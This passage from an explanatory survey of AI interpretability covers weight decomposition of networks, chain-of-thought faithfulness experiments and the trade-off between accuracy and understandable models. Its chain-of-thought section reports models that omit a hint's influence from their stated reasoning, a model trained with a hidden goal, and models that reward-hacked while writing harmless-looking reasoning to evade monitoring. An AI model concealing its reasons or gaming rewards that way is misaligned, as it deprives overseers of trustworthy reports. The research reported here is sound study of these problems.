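Autoencoders and transcoders add a second network, whose features may not correspond to anything in the first. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the company Goodfire, instead divide up the weights themselves. Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a remainder:

*W* = *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + *Δ*.

Each part reads one combination of activations, *V*, and writes to another, *U*. The parts and the remainder, *Δ*, add up exactly to the original matrix, so every part is part of the original network's computation.

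For the small loan network, a good division has one part that adds *a* to both units and another that adds *b* to the first unit and subtracts it from the second. Deleting the part that handles *b*, wholly or halfway, never changes the score, which is correct because the network doesn't use *b*. A unit-by-unit division would be worse, because deleting only the connection from *b* to the first unit lowers a city applicant's score from 2 to 1, which would make the network seem to use *b*.

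VPD searches for a good division by training the parts together with a small network that estimates, for each token, how necessary each part is. Training rewards divisions in which few parts are necessary. It also requires that the output stay nearly the same when the unnecessary parts are weakened by any amounts, in any combination. Some combinations are chosen at random, and others by an adversarial search for those that change the output most.

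Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts were in use, of which 205 were necessary for an average token. In one case, they examined how the model attends to the previous word. The largest part that shapes the queries was spread over all six attention heads in its layer, although researchers usually credit this behavior to a single head. Deleting that part greatly reduced attention to recent words, while deleting other parts that shape the queries had little effect.

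The division is still rough. The model's loss was 2.71, and with only the necessary parts switched on it was 2.94, about what the model had achieved after 12 percent of its training. After an adversarial search of 20 steps, the model's text still made some sense, but a search of 160 steps ruined its predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches would be desirable, but this result falls far short of it. With the same number of active parts, VPD reconstructed the model better than transcoders when each method used its usual training objective, but not when all the methods used the same objectives.

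VPD was clearly less prone than transcoders to *feature splitting*, where a larger dictionary breaks one broad feature into many narrow ones. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The number of VPD parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available increased eightfold. This suggests that the parts depend more on the model than on the dictionary size researchers choose, though it doesn't show that this is the only way to divide the model.

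Yan and colleagues approximate each weight matrix by the product of two sparse matrices, *W* ≈ *AB*, so that each unit between *A* and *B* reads from a few activations and writes to a few others. The method does not require training a replacement network, and it used less than 1 percent of the data that trained alternatives needed to produce replacements of equal quality. They tested it on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and on all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the much smaller GPT-2. The resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those of transcoders or a modified VPD, which is partly to be expected because the method limits connections by design. The parts it finds belong to *AB*, which is close to the original matrix but not identical.

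### Is the work worth doing?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the approach is mistaken because large networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain them, that would suggest the model was larger than it needed to be. A shorter account can leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

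Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results from past research. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to have a clear meaning in one dataset responded to different kinds of sentence in another. Researchers at DeepMind spent months studying one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but the circuit worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline in a test of detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits.

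The argument about terabytes resembles Rudin's claim that a perfect explanation would make the model unnecessary. It counts against trying to explain everything a model does, but an explanation of how a model closes a string can be short and correct without replacing the model. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because the quotation-mark circuit explains only how the model chooses between two marks, not how it handles strings that end in unusual ways, and nobody can tell from the circuit alone what it leaves out.

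Practitioners have become less ambitious. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". Nanda's team writes that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it made slow progress because it measured reconstruction instead of usefulness. It had expected classifiers built on sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. It now recommends choosing a concrete task, trying the simplest method first, and using more elaborate methods only if they do better.

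The team defends its work by arguing that incomplete understanding can still solve problems. Its main example is the Sonnet result, which came after Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay. Autoencoders have also helped researchers find things they didn't know about in advance, such as a hidden goal that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Because the researchers had to work out what the goal was, that experiment tests understanding itself.

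The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Steering with a vector resembles the work on patterns across neurons that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it in the Sonnet case. The result therefore supports studying a model's internals but gives little support to the more detailed work on features and circuits. Researchers still disagree about how much to invest in that work. Nanda's team grants that undirected research might produce the larger breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of such research the field should do. VPD is a reason to continue the detailed work, but the evidence so far comes only from a small model.

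### Timing and object as two dimensions

The two-way split puts all of this under post-hoc explanation, next to LIME. The survey by Gao and colleagues does so on the ground that post-hoc methods rely on approximations instead of the model's own computation, though it allows that interventions partly escape this. The description fits a transcoder but not an intervention on an activation, or VPD's exact division of the weights. The two distinctions drawn earlier, timing and object, describe the field better:

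| | About inputs and outputs | About the parts in between |
|---|---|---|
| Secured in training | A risk that never falls with age | Additive curves, concept bottlenecks, weight-sparse transformers |
| Found after training | LIME, Shapley values, counterfactuals | Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits, divided weights |

Each dimension has its own difficulty. Researchers who study only outputs cannot distinguish two models that agree on every input. Those who wait until training is over can look inside the network, but it may not contain parts simple enough to describe, and there may be more than one correct way to describe them. Rudin's objection to surrogates concerns the first difficulty and the XOR experiment concerns the second, so answering one does not answer the other.

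Neither dimension of the table measures faithfulness. A transcoder and an ablation belong in the same cell, but the transcoder's features describe a replacement for part of the network, and only tests on the original network can show whether they describe it too. A concept bottleneck is part of the model's computation by design, but its variables can still carry information beyond the concepts they are labeled with.

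## A language model's own account of its reasoning

A language model can also explain itself in ordinary words. A user can ask it to explain an answer it has already given, or the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this written reasoning a *chain of thought*.

Most language models write one token at a time and compute each one from the text so far, so it matters whether an explanation comes before or after the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, so it is post-hoc, like a saliency map. A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model writes it first.

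### An explanation requested after the answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, roughly by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other computed the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number in the nineties that ends in 5 is 95.

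When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. As far as circuit tracing can show, the model didn't use this method. It had probably learned the description from people's written explanations of addition, and had separately learned to add by predicting sums.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists this case as an example of unfaithful chain of thought. But the model explained itself after it had already answered, so the case is evidence only about explanations given on request. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used that 1 to work out the answer, and the description might have been true.

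Lipton noted that people's reasons may also come from a different process than their decisions, and that people have none of his three kinds of transparency. An adult who sees at once that 36 + 59 is 95 might also describe carrying the one. This comparison is a fair reply to anyone who demands more of a model than of a person, but it doesn't make the model's explanation more accurate. A model is also easier to check than a person. A program can make a model decide the same loan application thousands of times, with one fact changed and no memory of earlier decisions, which is impossible with a loan officer.

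### Reasoning written before the answer

A language model generates a chain of thought from the question, then generates the answer from both. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model is asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 30 cm. The 13 is already in the text when the model computes the perimeter, so changing it to 14 might change the answer to 31. A written step like this can be part of the computation that produces the output, which was the survey's test for an intrinsic method.

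However, the answer *y* also depends directly on the prompt *x*, so the model may ignore the reasoning *c* that it wrote. The reasoning can also depend on the prompt in ways that the text doesn't mention. Suppose the prompt falsely states that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning that statement. The written 32 then determines the answer, but a reader who trusts the text will suspect an arithmetic error and not look for the cause in the prompt.

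Madsen and colleagues are right that ordinary training doesn't require a model's account of its reasoning to give the real reasons. But their objection that training doesn't connect the account to the computation is too strong for a chain of thought, because that text is an input to everything the model computes afterwards.

### Planting a hint

To find out whether a chain of thought gives the real reasons for a model's answer, researchers need a case where they already know one of those reasons. They can create such a case by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether it changes the answer.

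In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing multiple-choice example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for the new question too. When this led to a wrong answer, they argued for it in detail but never mentioned the position. Barez and colleagues, describing the experiment, report that accuracy fell by up to 36 percent, though elsewhere they give this figure as the share of answers that changed.

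Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through problems at length. In one example, a model correctly answers that the Mississippian culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The researchers then add to the question that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is the Hohokam, and keep the case only if the model switches to that answer. A second language model judges whether the chain of thought admits that the professor's opinion changed the model's answer, which takes more than repeating the opinion. The table gives the percentage of switched answers for which the chain of thought admits this.

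| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| Black square beside an option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| Long argument for an option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| Answer inserted as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

When the hint was a user asking "Are you sure?", almost no model ever admitted its influence.

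Even an honest model might not score 100 percent, because models sometimes switch answers by chance. If 10 percent of answers switch to the suggested option when a hint is given, and 2 percent would have switched to it anyway, then the hint didn't cause a fifth of the switches and the model has no influence to report in those cases. Chance switching can't explain disclosure rates near zero, or the gap between the two kinds of model.

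Chua and Evans suspect that the gap comes from training. Developers trained DeepSeek-R1 mainly on whether its final answers were correct, whereas ordinary models often learn from a reward model that also scores the reasoning. When the researchers had GPT-4o act as a reward model, it preferred responses that hid the hint. This evidence is indirect because they didn't have the reward models that developers actually used.

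In the same year, Yanda Chen's team at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using them in about 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. DeepSeek-R1 had earlier admitted using the professor's opinion in 59 percent of cases, so one can't learn much about a model from a single rate without also knowing which hints and which judge were used.

These models are all from early 2025 or before. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, the newest from early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29 percent of those given with a hint. The rate at which models admitted the hint's influence ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on training method and model family than on size. Small differences between models mean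 little, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

In a keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it. The gap could also arise simply because final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, users who see only the answer will miss most of the mentions.

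### Whether leaving something out is unfaithful

Barez and colleagues require that the steps in a chain of thought be sound, that the answer depend on them, and that they include every relevant cause of the answer. The hint experiments show chains of thought that leave out a relevant cause. As an example of unsound steps, Barez and colleagues cite a model that wrongly calculated a side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, used the correct value of 13. As an example of an answer that didn't depend on the steps, they cite a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". They suspect that these failures stem from the transformer architecture, which computes along many paths at once, while a text can present only one sequence of steps.

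"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" argues that people can keep using chain of thought but should stop treating it as sufficient evidence of how a model works. The paper estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique presented it as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 on medicine.

Two of the three requirements are questionable. If faithfulness means matching the model's computation, an accurate account of bad reasoning is faithful, so soundness shouldn't be part of the definition. The answer staying at 12 after the step was deleted is also weak evidence that the model didn't use the step, because it may have used the step and still had another way to reach 12.

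Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, attack the third requirement. Any short text has to leave things out, they argue, so a missing hint may show that an explanation is incomplete and not that it is false. They also measured whether reasoning that never mentions a hint still transmits its influence. Let *p* be the probability of the suggested answer, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, and *c*ₕ the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. Then

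direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

Suppose *p* is 0.1 without any hint. If adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises *p* to 0.3, the direct effect is 0.2. If removing the hint but keeping the reasoning it produced gives a *p* of 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.3. In three small models, the indirect effect of the professor's opinion was clearly different from zero on every task. So the reasoning affected the answer, even when it didn't mention the professor.

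The professor's opinion changed the model's reasoning, and that reasoning changed its answer. Such reasoning is therefore not always a rationalisation added to a finished decision. But it doesn't fully explain why the model chose its answer, because the text leaves out the influence of the professor's opinion.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a model is more likely to mention the hint at least once if it gets more attempts. With 16 attempts, Google's gemma-3-4b mentioned the professor's opinion at least once about 90 percent of the time. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13 percent of attempts would also mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a user normally reads only one attempt. Zaman and Srivastava attribute many omissions to tight length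 limits, but Young reports that in the Anthropic study, reasoning that left out a hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Their judge model was also unreliable at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36 percent of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint really did, and it missed 69 percent of the texts that did. Two of their other tests gave the same results when they excluded every text that contained any of the hint's words.

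### Tasks that need written steps

The hint experiments use questions that a model can often answer without writing anything, and copying a professor's answer takes no reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers harder tasks. METR suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad, not as a story about the model's thinking. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can compute for one token. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A reader can then see much of what the model needed for the task. METR thinks this may be enough to monitor models in practice, even if the text is never a complete record.

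Even if a model needs to write something to solve a problem, it may not need those particular words. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which specially trained models could solve some problems only with the help of meaningless dots. The dots gave the models room to compute but revealed nothing about the computation. A better test of whether the words matter is to change one written step and see whether the answer changes to match, although the altered text may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

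The two sides are mostly talking about different tasks. A model that plans a long task will probably have to write down much of its plan, but when a model assesses loan applications, a postcode can influence its decision without appearing in its written reasoning, because the task doesn't require the model to mention it.

Researchers at AI developers have also concluded that chains of thought are informative but not fully reliable. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that chains of thought could reveal when a model was exploiting flaws in a task to earn its reward. But when training also penalised suspicious-looking reasoning, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating. In the Anthropic study, models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. A chain of thought that describes cheating is therefore useful evidence,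 but the lack of such a description is only weak evidence of honesty. The strength of that evidence depends on how the developer trained the model, so rates from 2025 may not hold for newer models.

### Training models to describe their own activations

Ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description, so some researchers train for it directly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to describe its own internals, and whether it does so better than a different model trained to describe those same internals. Such an advantage is called *privileged access*.

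*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that studies of this kind have found that a model describes its own activations better than another model does, but doubts that this amounts to introspection. A model already works with its own activations, whereas another model must first learn to translate them, so one would expect the first to do better even without introspection. For explanation, it matters more whether the descriptions are accurate than whether they come from introspection.

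A model's report of its own activations is easier to check for accuracy than a chain of thought, because researchers can compare it with the recorded value. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains a model to report numbers such as the activation of one particular unit at the word "hello". A model might still learn to guess the number from the words alone, which seems to be the "causal bypass" of the title. Researchers could detect such guessing by changing the activation, keeping the words the same, and checking whether the reported number changes too.

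A rejected loan applicant wants to know the reason for the refusal, not the value of a unit in the network, but nobody has a list of correct reasons to train a model on. Hint experiments provide something close to such a list, since the researchers know that the hint changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava warn against relying on these experiments for training, because a model could learn to mention artificial hints and still leave out the influences that matter in real use.

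## Whether understandable models must be less accurate

Neither post-hoc explanations nor a model's written reasoning reliably gives the real reasons for an output. The obvious alternative is to use only models that people can understand. The usual objection is that such models are less accurate, so a hospital that insisted on one would get more wrong predictions.

### A curve drawn without data

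The best-known diagram of this trade-off comes from DARPA, the American military's research agency, which used it in 2016 to announce a programme on explainable AI. It plots kinds of model by accuracy and explainability, with deep learning as the most accurate and decision trees as the most explainable. Rudin points out that the diagram is not based on data and its axes have no units. She also doubts that a fair experiment could produce it, because the experiment might compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

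Rudin claims that a trade-off between accuracy and understandability isn't *necessary*, especially for tables with meaningful columns. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin built an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that understandable models and black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data.

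The curve also assumes that the data never change. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by interpreting its results, correcting the data and building better inputs, and the most accurate models it found were sparse. This shows that understanding a model can improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model has to be understandable by design. The LIME paper also reports improving a black box after an explanation exposed its reliance on message headers.

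In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) go further and say that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model, even for deep neural networks. This claim needs a general argument, because a few successful projects can't establish it.

### Many good models

On the training data, a restriction can never help. If every model in a simple class also belongs to a larger class, the best simple model can't fit the data better than the best model in the larger class. But a large class has a disadvantage on new data, because among so many candidates some will fit the training data by luck. Rudin and Carlson give a standard result for a class of |*F*| models and *n* training examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every model in the class satisfies

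error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(ln|*F*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*].

With 10,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05, the last term is 2.9 percentage points for a class of a million models and 10.8 points for a class of 10¹⁰⁰. These are upper limits, and large networks often do much better. Still, a simple model can fit the training data slightly worse than a complex one and predict new cases just as well.

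How much worse it fits depends on how many good models there are. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, develop the following argument:

1. A limited amount of data often allows many different models to predict about equally well.
2. The larger this collection of good models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one.
3. An accurate and understandable model therefore often exists, and people should look for it before they settle for a black box.

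The collection is called the *Rashomon set*, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. For a class of models *F*, it is

{*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *θ*},

where *L* is the error on the training data, *f*\* is the best model in the class and *θ* is the tolerance. If the best decision tree misclassifies 30 percent of cases and *θ* is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 31 percent. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

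Semenova and colleagues prove the second step most directly for a case where the simple models are a random sample of a larger class. If the larger class has 100,000 models and 1 percent of them are good, a random sample of 526 will almost certainly include a good one, because the chance that all of them are bad is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. If only 0.1 percent are good, the sample needs 5,156 models.

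Semenova and colleagues admit that, in reality, simple models aren't drawn at random. Short rule lists resemble one another, so they might all be bad. The researchers therefore also consider a more natural condition, in which every complex model has a simple model close to it and small changes to a model change its error only slightly. A good complex model then has a simple model close to it that is nearly as good. Nobody can confirm in advance that a particular problem meets the requirements of their first guarantee, because that guarantee concerns errors in the whole population, not just in the sample.

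They also made decision trees deeper or polynomials more complex, step by step, on 52 public datasets. On all 52, the error at first fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or grew. Then the error levelled off and the ratio shrank, so the extra complexity was mostly adding bad models. This shows that adding complexity eventually stops reducing the error within these families, but not that a small tree is as accurate as the best neural network.

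Simple models often do well, and *noise*, meaning variation in the outcomes that the inputs can't predict, may explain why. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that people who suspect noise in their data should expect simpler models to perform well. For example, court records leave out much of what determines whether someone will be arrested, so even an excellent model will make many mistakes, and a crude one may make only slightly more. Classifying photographs involves less noise, because the picture usually shows whether the animal is a husky.

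### Three rules and 130 factors

Rudin's main example is an algorithm called CORELS, which learns a *rule list*, a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. It searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules).

With *λ* = 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. In an invented example, a list of two rules misclassifies 38 percent of cases, and a third rule would lower this to 35 percent. The totals are 0.38 + 0.02 = 0.40 and 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38, so the longer list is better. A fourth rule that lowered the error only to 34.5 percent would raise the total to 0.385, so CORELS would leave it out.

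From the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this list:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest.

A 22-year-old woman with two prior offences doesn't match the first rule but does match the second, so the list predicts an arrest. At 24, with the same record, she matches no rule and the list predicts no arrest. The list also predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no prior offences. A judge may find that unacceptable, but anyone who reads the list can see the rule and object to it.

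COMPAS, the courts' secret tool, uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that its rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the Broward County data were similar to those of the three rules. Having so many factors also creates more chances for typing errors. If people enter 1 percent of the factors wrongly, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

This is good evidence that the extra factors added little accuracy in Broward County, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and a modern learning algorithm might have beaten it. The rule list may also have had an advantage, since CORELS learned it from Broward County's own records. But Rudin cites other comparisons in which understandable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, and Laub and colleagues cite a 2023 study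 by Wang and colleagues with the same result.

### Benchmarks on tables

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared understandable models on 216 real tables. They tried nine methods on the 137 tables that called for predicting a number and seven on the 79 that called for a yes-or-no answer. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) did best on both kinds of task. Like the later model of the pneumonia data, it adds up curves and pairwise terms fitted with decision trees.

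On the number tasks, symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, scored slightly below the EBM, but the difference was not statistically significant. Plain linear models were near the bottom. On the yes-or-no questions, the EBM had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to rank. Someone who tries only a linear model may therefore conclude that understandable models must be far less accurate, when an EBM would have been much more accurate than the linear model.

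Rudin complains that researchers who propose a complicated model have little reason to tune the simple ones they compare it with. Comparisons between understandable models can have the same problem. IGANN's developers found that their additive neural network could outperform the EBM. Billa and colleagues found the opposite, and point out that the earlier comparison had not allowed the EBM any interactions.

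Billa and colleagues didn't test black boxes, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an understandable model. *TabArena* (2025) shows that there is a trade-off for linear models. It ranks many kinds of model by Elo rating, the system used for chess players. Its best linear entry scored 919, while a tuned neural network scored 1,569. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that large means the network would beat the linear model on about 98 percent of datasets.

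Black-box models have also improved since Rudin wrote. *Tabular foundation models* are networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. Such a model reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks its own foundation model 11th of 99 methods on TabArena's tables, with a rating of 1,676. On another benchmark's numerical tasks, most of the methods ahead of it were other foundation models.

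Ratings show how often a model wins, but not by how much. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ten models identified which of 442,067 Americans in a survey had ever had a heart attack. The best, a foundation model, had an AUC of 0.8440, compared with 0.8430 for the EBM and 0.8405 for logistic regression. The researchers had first removed two inputs that can result from a diagnosis, such as a chest scan. This lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly 50 times the gap between the EBM and the foundation model. In this survey, which is only one case, the choice of inputs affected accuracy far more than the choice of model.

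Researchers can also make part of a foundation model readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that gives each past case a weight in the prediction that users can inspect. On 55 tables, its accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of that of a comparable model without such weights. But, as in ProtoPNet, an opaque network still computes the representation that determines which cases count as similar.

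### Pixels and text

The argument from many good models requires that simple models can come close to complex ones. They can't do so on photographs if "simple" means a few rules about pixels. Thousands of different networks might recognise birds equally well while no short list of rules comes close, so the existence of many good models doesn't guarantee a simple one. Rudin and Carlson accept that deep learning leads in computer vision, and Rudin says the choice of algorithm matters when the inputs are raw pixels or sounds.

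She solves this by defining interpretability differently for images, with the prototype network as her example. Prototype networks are about as accurate as the networks they are built from, but like the other image designs, they leave part of the computation opaque. So the claim that understandable image models can match the accuracy of black boxes is plausible only if "understandable" means something weaker than it does for a rule list.

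The drawbacks of understandable models are easier to see in language models. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers need far more computation than equally capable dense models, and Steerling-8B scored below the average of its peers, though those peers used more computing power.

### Finding the simple model

Even if a simple and accurate model exists, it can be hard to find. Doctors often use scoring systems that give a patient a whole number of points for each fact about them. If a program can choose any whole number from −10 to 10 for each of 20 facts, there are 21²⁰ possible systems, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is quick but tends to give inaccurate scores. According to Rudin, one of her collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand.

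Better algorithms have made many such searches practical. Trying every rule list for a fairly small dataset could take a laptop until the end of the universe, but CORELS found the best list for Broward County in under a minute by ruling out huge numbers of lists at once. The penalty on rules allows one such shortcut. With *λ* = 0.01, once the search has found a list with a total of 0.38, no list with 38 or more rules can beat it, because the penalty alone is at least 0.38.

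The searches are still slow. In tests by Billa and colleagues, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree took about 100 times as long as the ordinary method. Its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate. Because the search is slow, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms first. If very different algorithms predict about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search for an understandable model is more likely to succeed.

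### When the pattern itself is complicated

Rudin argues that if a pattern is important enough for a black box to exploit, an understandable model might find it too. This depends on whether the understandable model can represent the pattern. Suppose a machine fails exactly when an odd number of its ten switches are on, and all combinations of switches are equally common. An additive model trained in the usual way would give every combination a 50 percent chance of failure, even with a term for every pair of switches. A decision tree could get every case right, but only with 1,024 end points. A neural network might learn to predict every case correctly.

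Yet the pattern takes only one sentence to describe. If an engineer added "odd number of switches on" as an input, a single rule would be enough. Rudin's team did something similar when it built better inputs for the electrical grid. But the engineer has to suspect the pattern first, and some useful patterns may have no short description in human vocabulary. Rudin says that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. Her claim carries some weight because she has worked on many such problems, but most of them involved tables with meaningful columns.

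### Equally accurate models with different reasons

A large Rashomon set also has a less welcome consequence. Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers:

| Past borrowers | Number | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears and low income | 42 | 38 |
| Arrears only | 4 | 2 |
| Low income only | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | 50 | 5 |

The lender could refuse people with arrears, people with a low income, people with either problem, or only people with both. Each rule misclassifies 13 of the 100 borrowers, and all four are easy to understand.

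All four rules refuse a new applicant who has both problems, but for different reasons. If the applicant pays off the arrears, two of the rules will approve the loan and two will still refuse it. Whichever rule the lender adopts, its explanation will be perfectly faithful to that rule, but the data gave the lender no reason to prefer it to the others. Intrinsic interpretability makes this arbitrariness easier to notice but can't remove it.

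Rudin considers having many good models an advantage, because an expert can choose the most sensible one without losing accuracy. A doctor could reject a rule that treats asthma as protective in favour of an equally accurate one that doesn't. But a lender could use the same freedom to pick the rule whose reasons sound most respectable.

One safeguard is to examine all the good models instead of just one. Semenova and colleagues cite Fisher and colleagues (2019), who measure how much an input's importance varies across these models. In the loan example, arrears are decisive under one rule and irrelevant under another, so the lender can't tell from these records how much arrears matter. If an input were important in every good model, the lender would have much better grounds for citing it.

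Equally accurate models sometimes make similar predictions, though. In the heart-attack survey, the predictions of the tree-based black boxes had correlations of about 0.99 with the EBM's. The correlation was only 0.83 for the foundation models, but this may be partly because Bin Tareaf and colleagues gave the rarer heart-attack cases extra weight when they trained the EBM and the tree-based models, but not when they used the foundation models. Such weighting changes the scale of the predicted probabilities.

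### Tables, images and text

For tables with meaningful columns, DARPA's curve is a poor guide. An EBM or a short rule list will often predict about as well as a black box, so an organisation that wants to use a black box should first show that the black box predicts better than a well-tuned understandable model. Beating a linear model is not enough to show this. Anyone claiming that an understandable model matches black boxes should likewise compare it with stronger ones than those from 2018. An understandable model could still be much less accurate if the outcome depends on many inputs in combination.

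For images, designers can often make the last step of a network's computation understandable with little or no loss of accuracy. Nobody has shown that they can do the same for the whole computation. Many different networks can be accurate, but that is no reason to expect one of them to be simple.

For language models, there is currently a trade-off, at least between understandability and computing power. Guide Labs' experiments suggest that the extra computing power a concept layer needs doesn't grow with the size of the model, but the layer makes only a small part of the model understandable.

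## What people do with transparent models and explanations

People accept the drawbacks of an understandable model, or take the trouble to explain a black box, because they expect the understanding to be useful. It might help them predict the model's output, follow its good advice and ignore its bad advice, catch its mistakes, or make better decisions with the model than without it. These benefits don't always come together. For example, a nurse who can work out a risk score by hand may still accept a score that is absurd for her patient.

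### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The regression used either two facts about each apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

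In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. Judging from the published test statistic, their average error was almost 0.9 standard deviations lower than everyone else's. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

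The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who saw the coefficients could have worked this out, but they corrected the prediction less than people who didn't see them.

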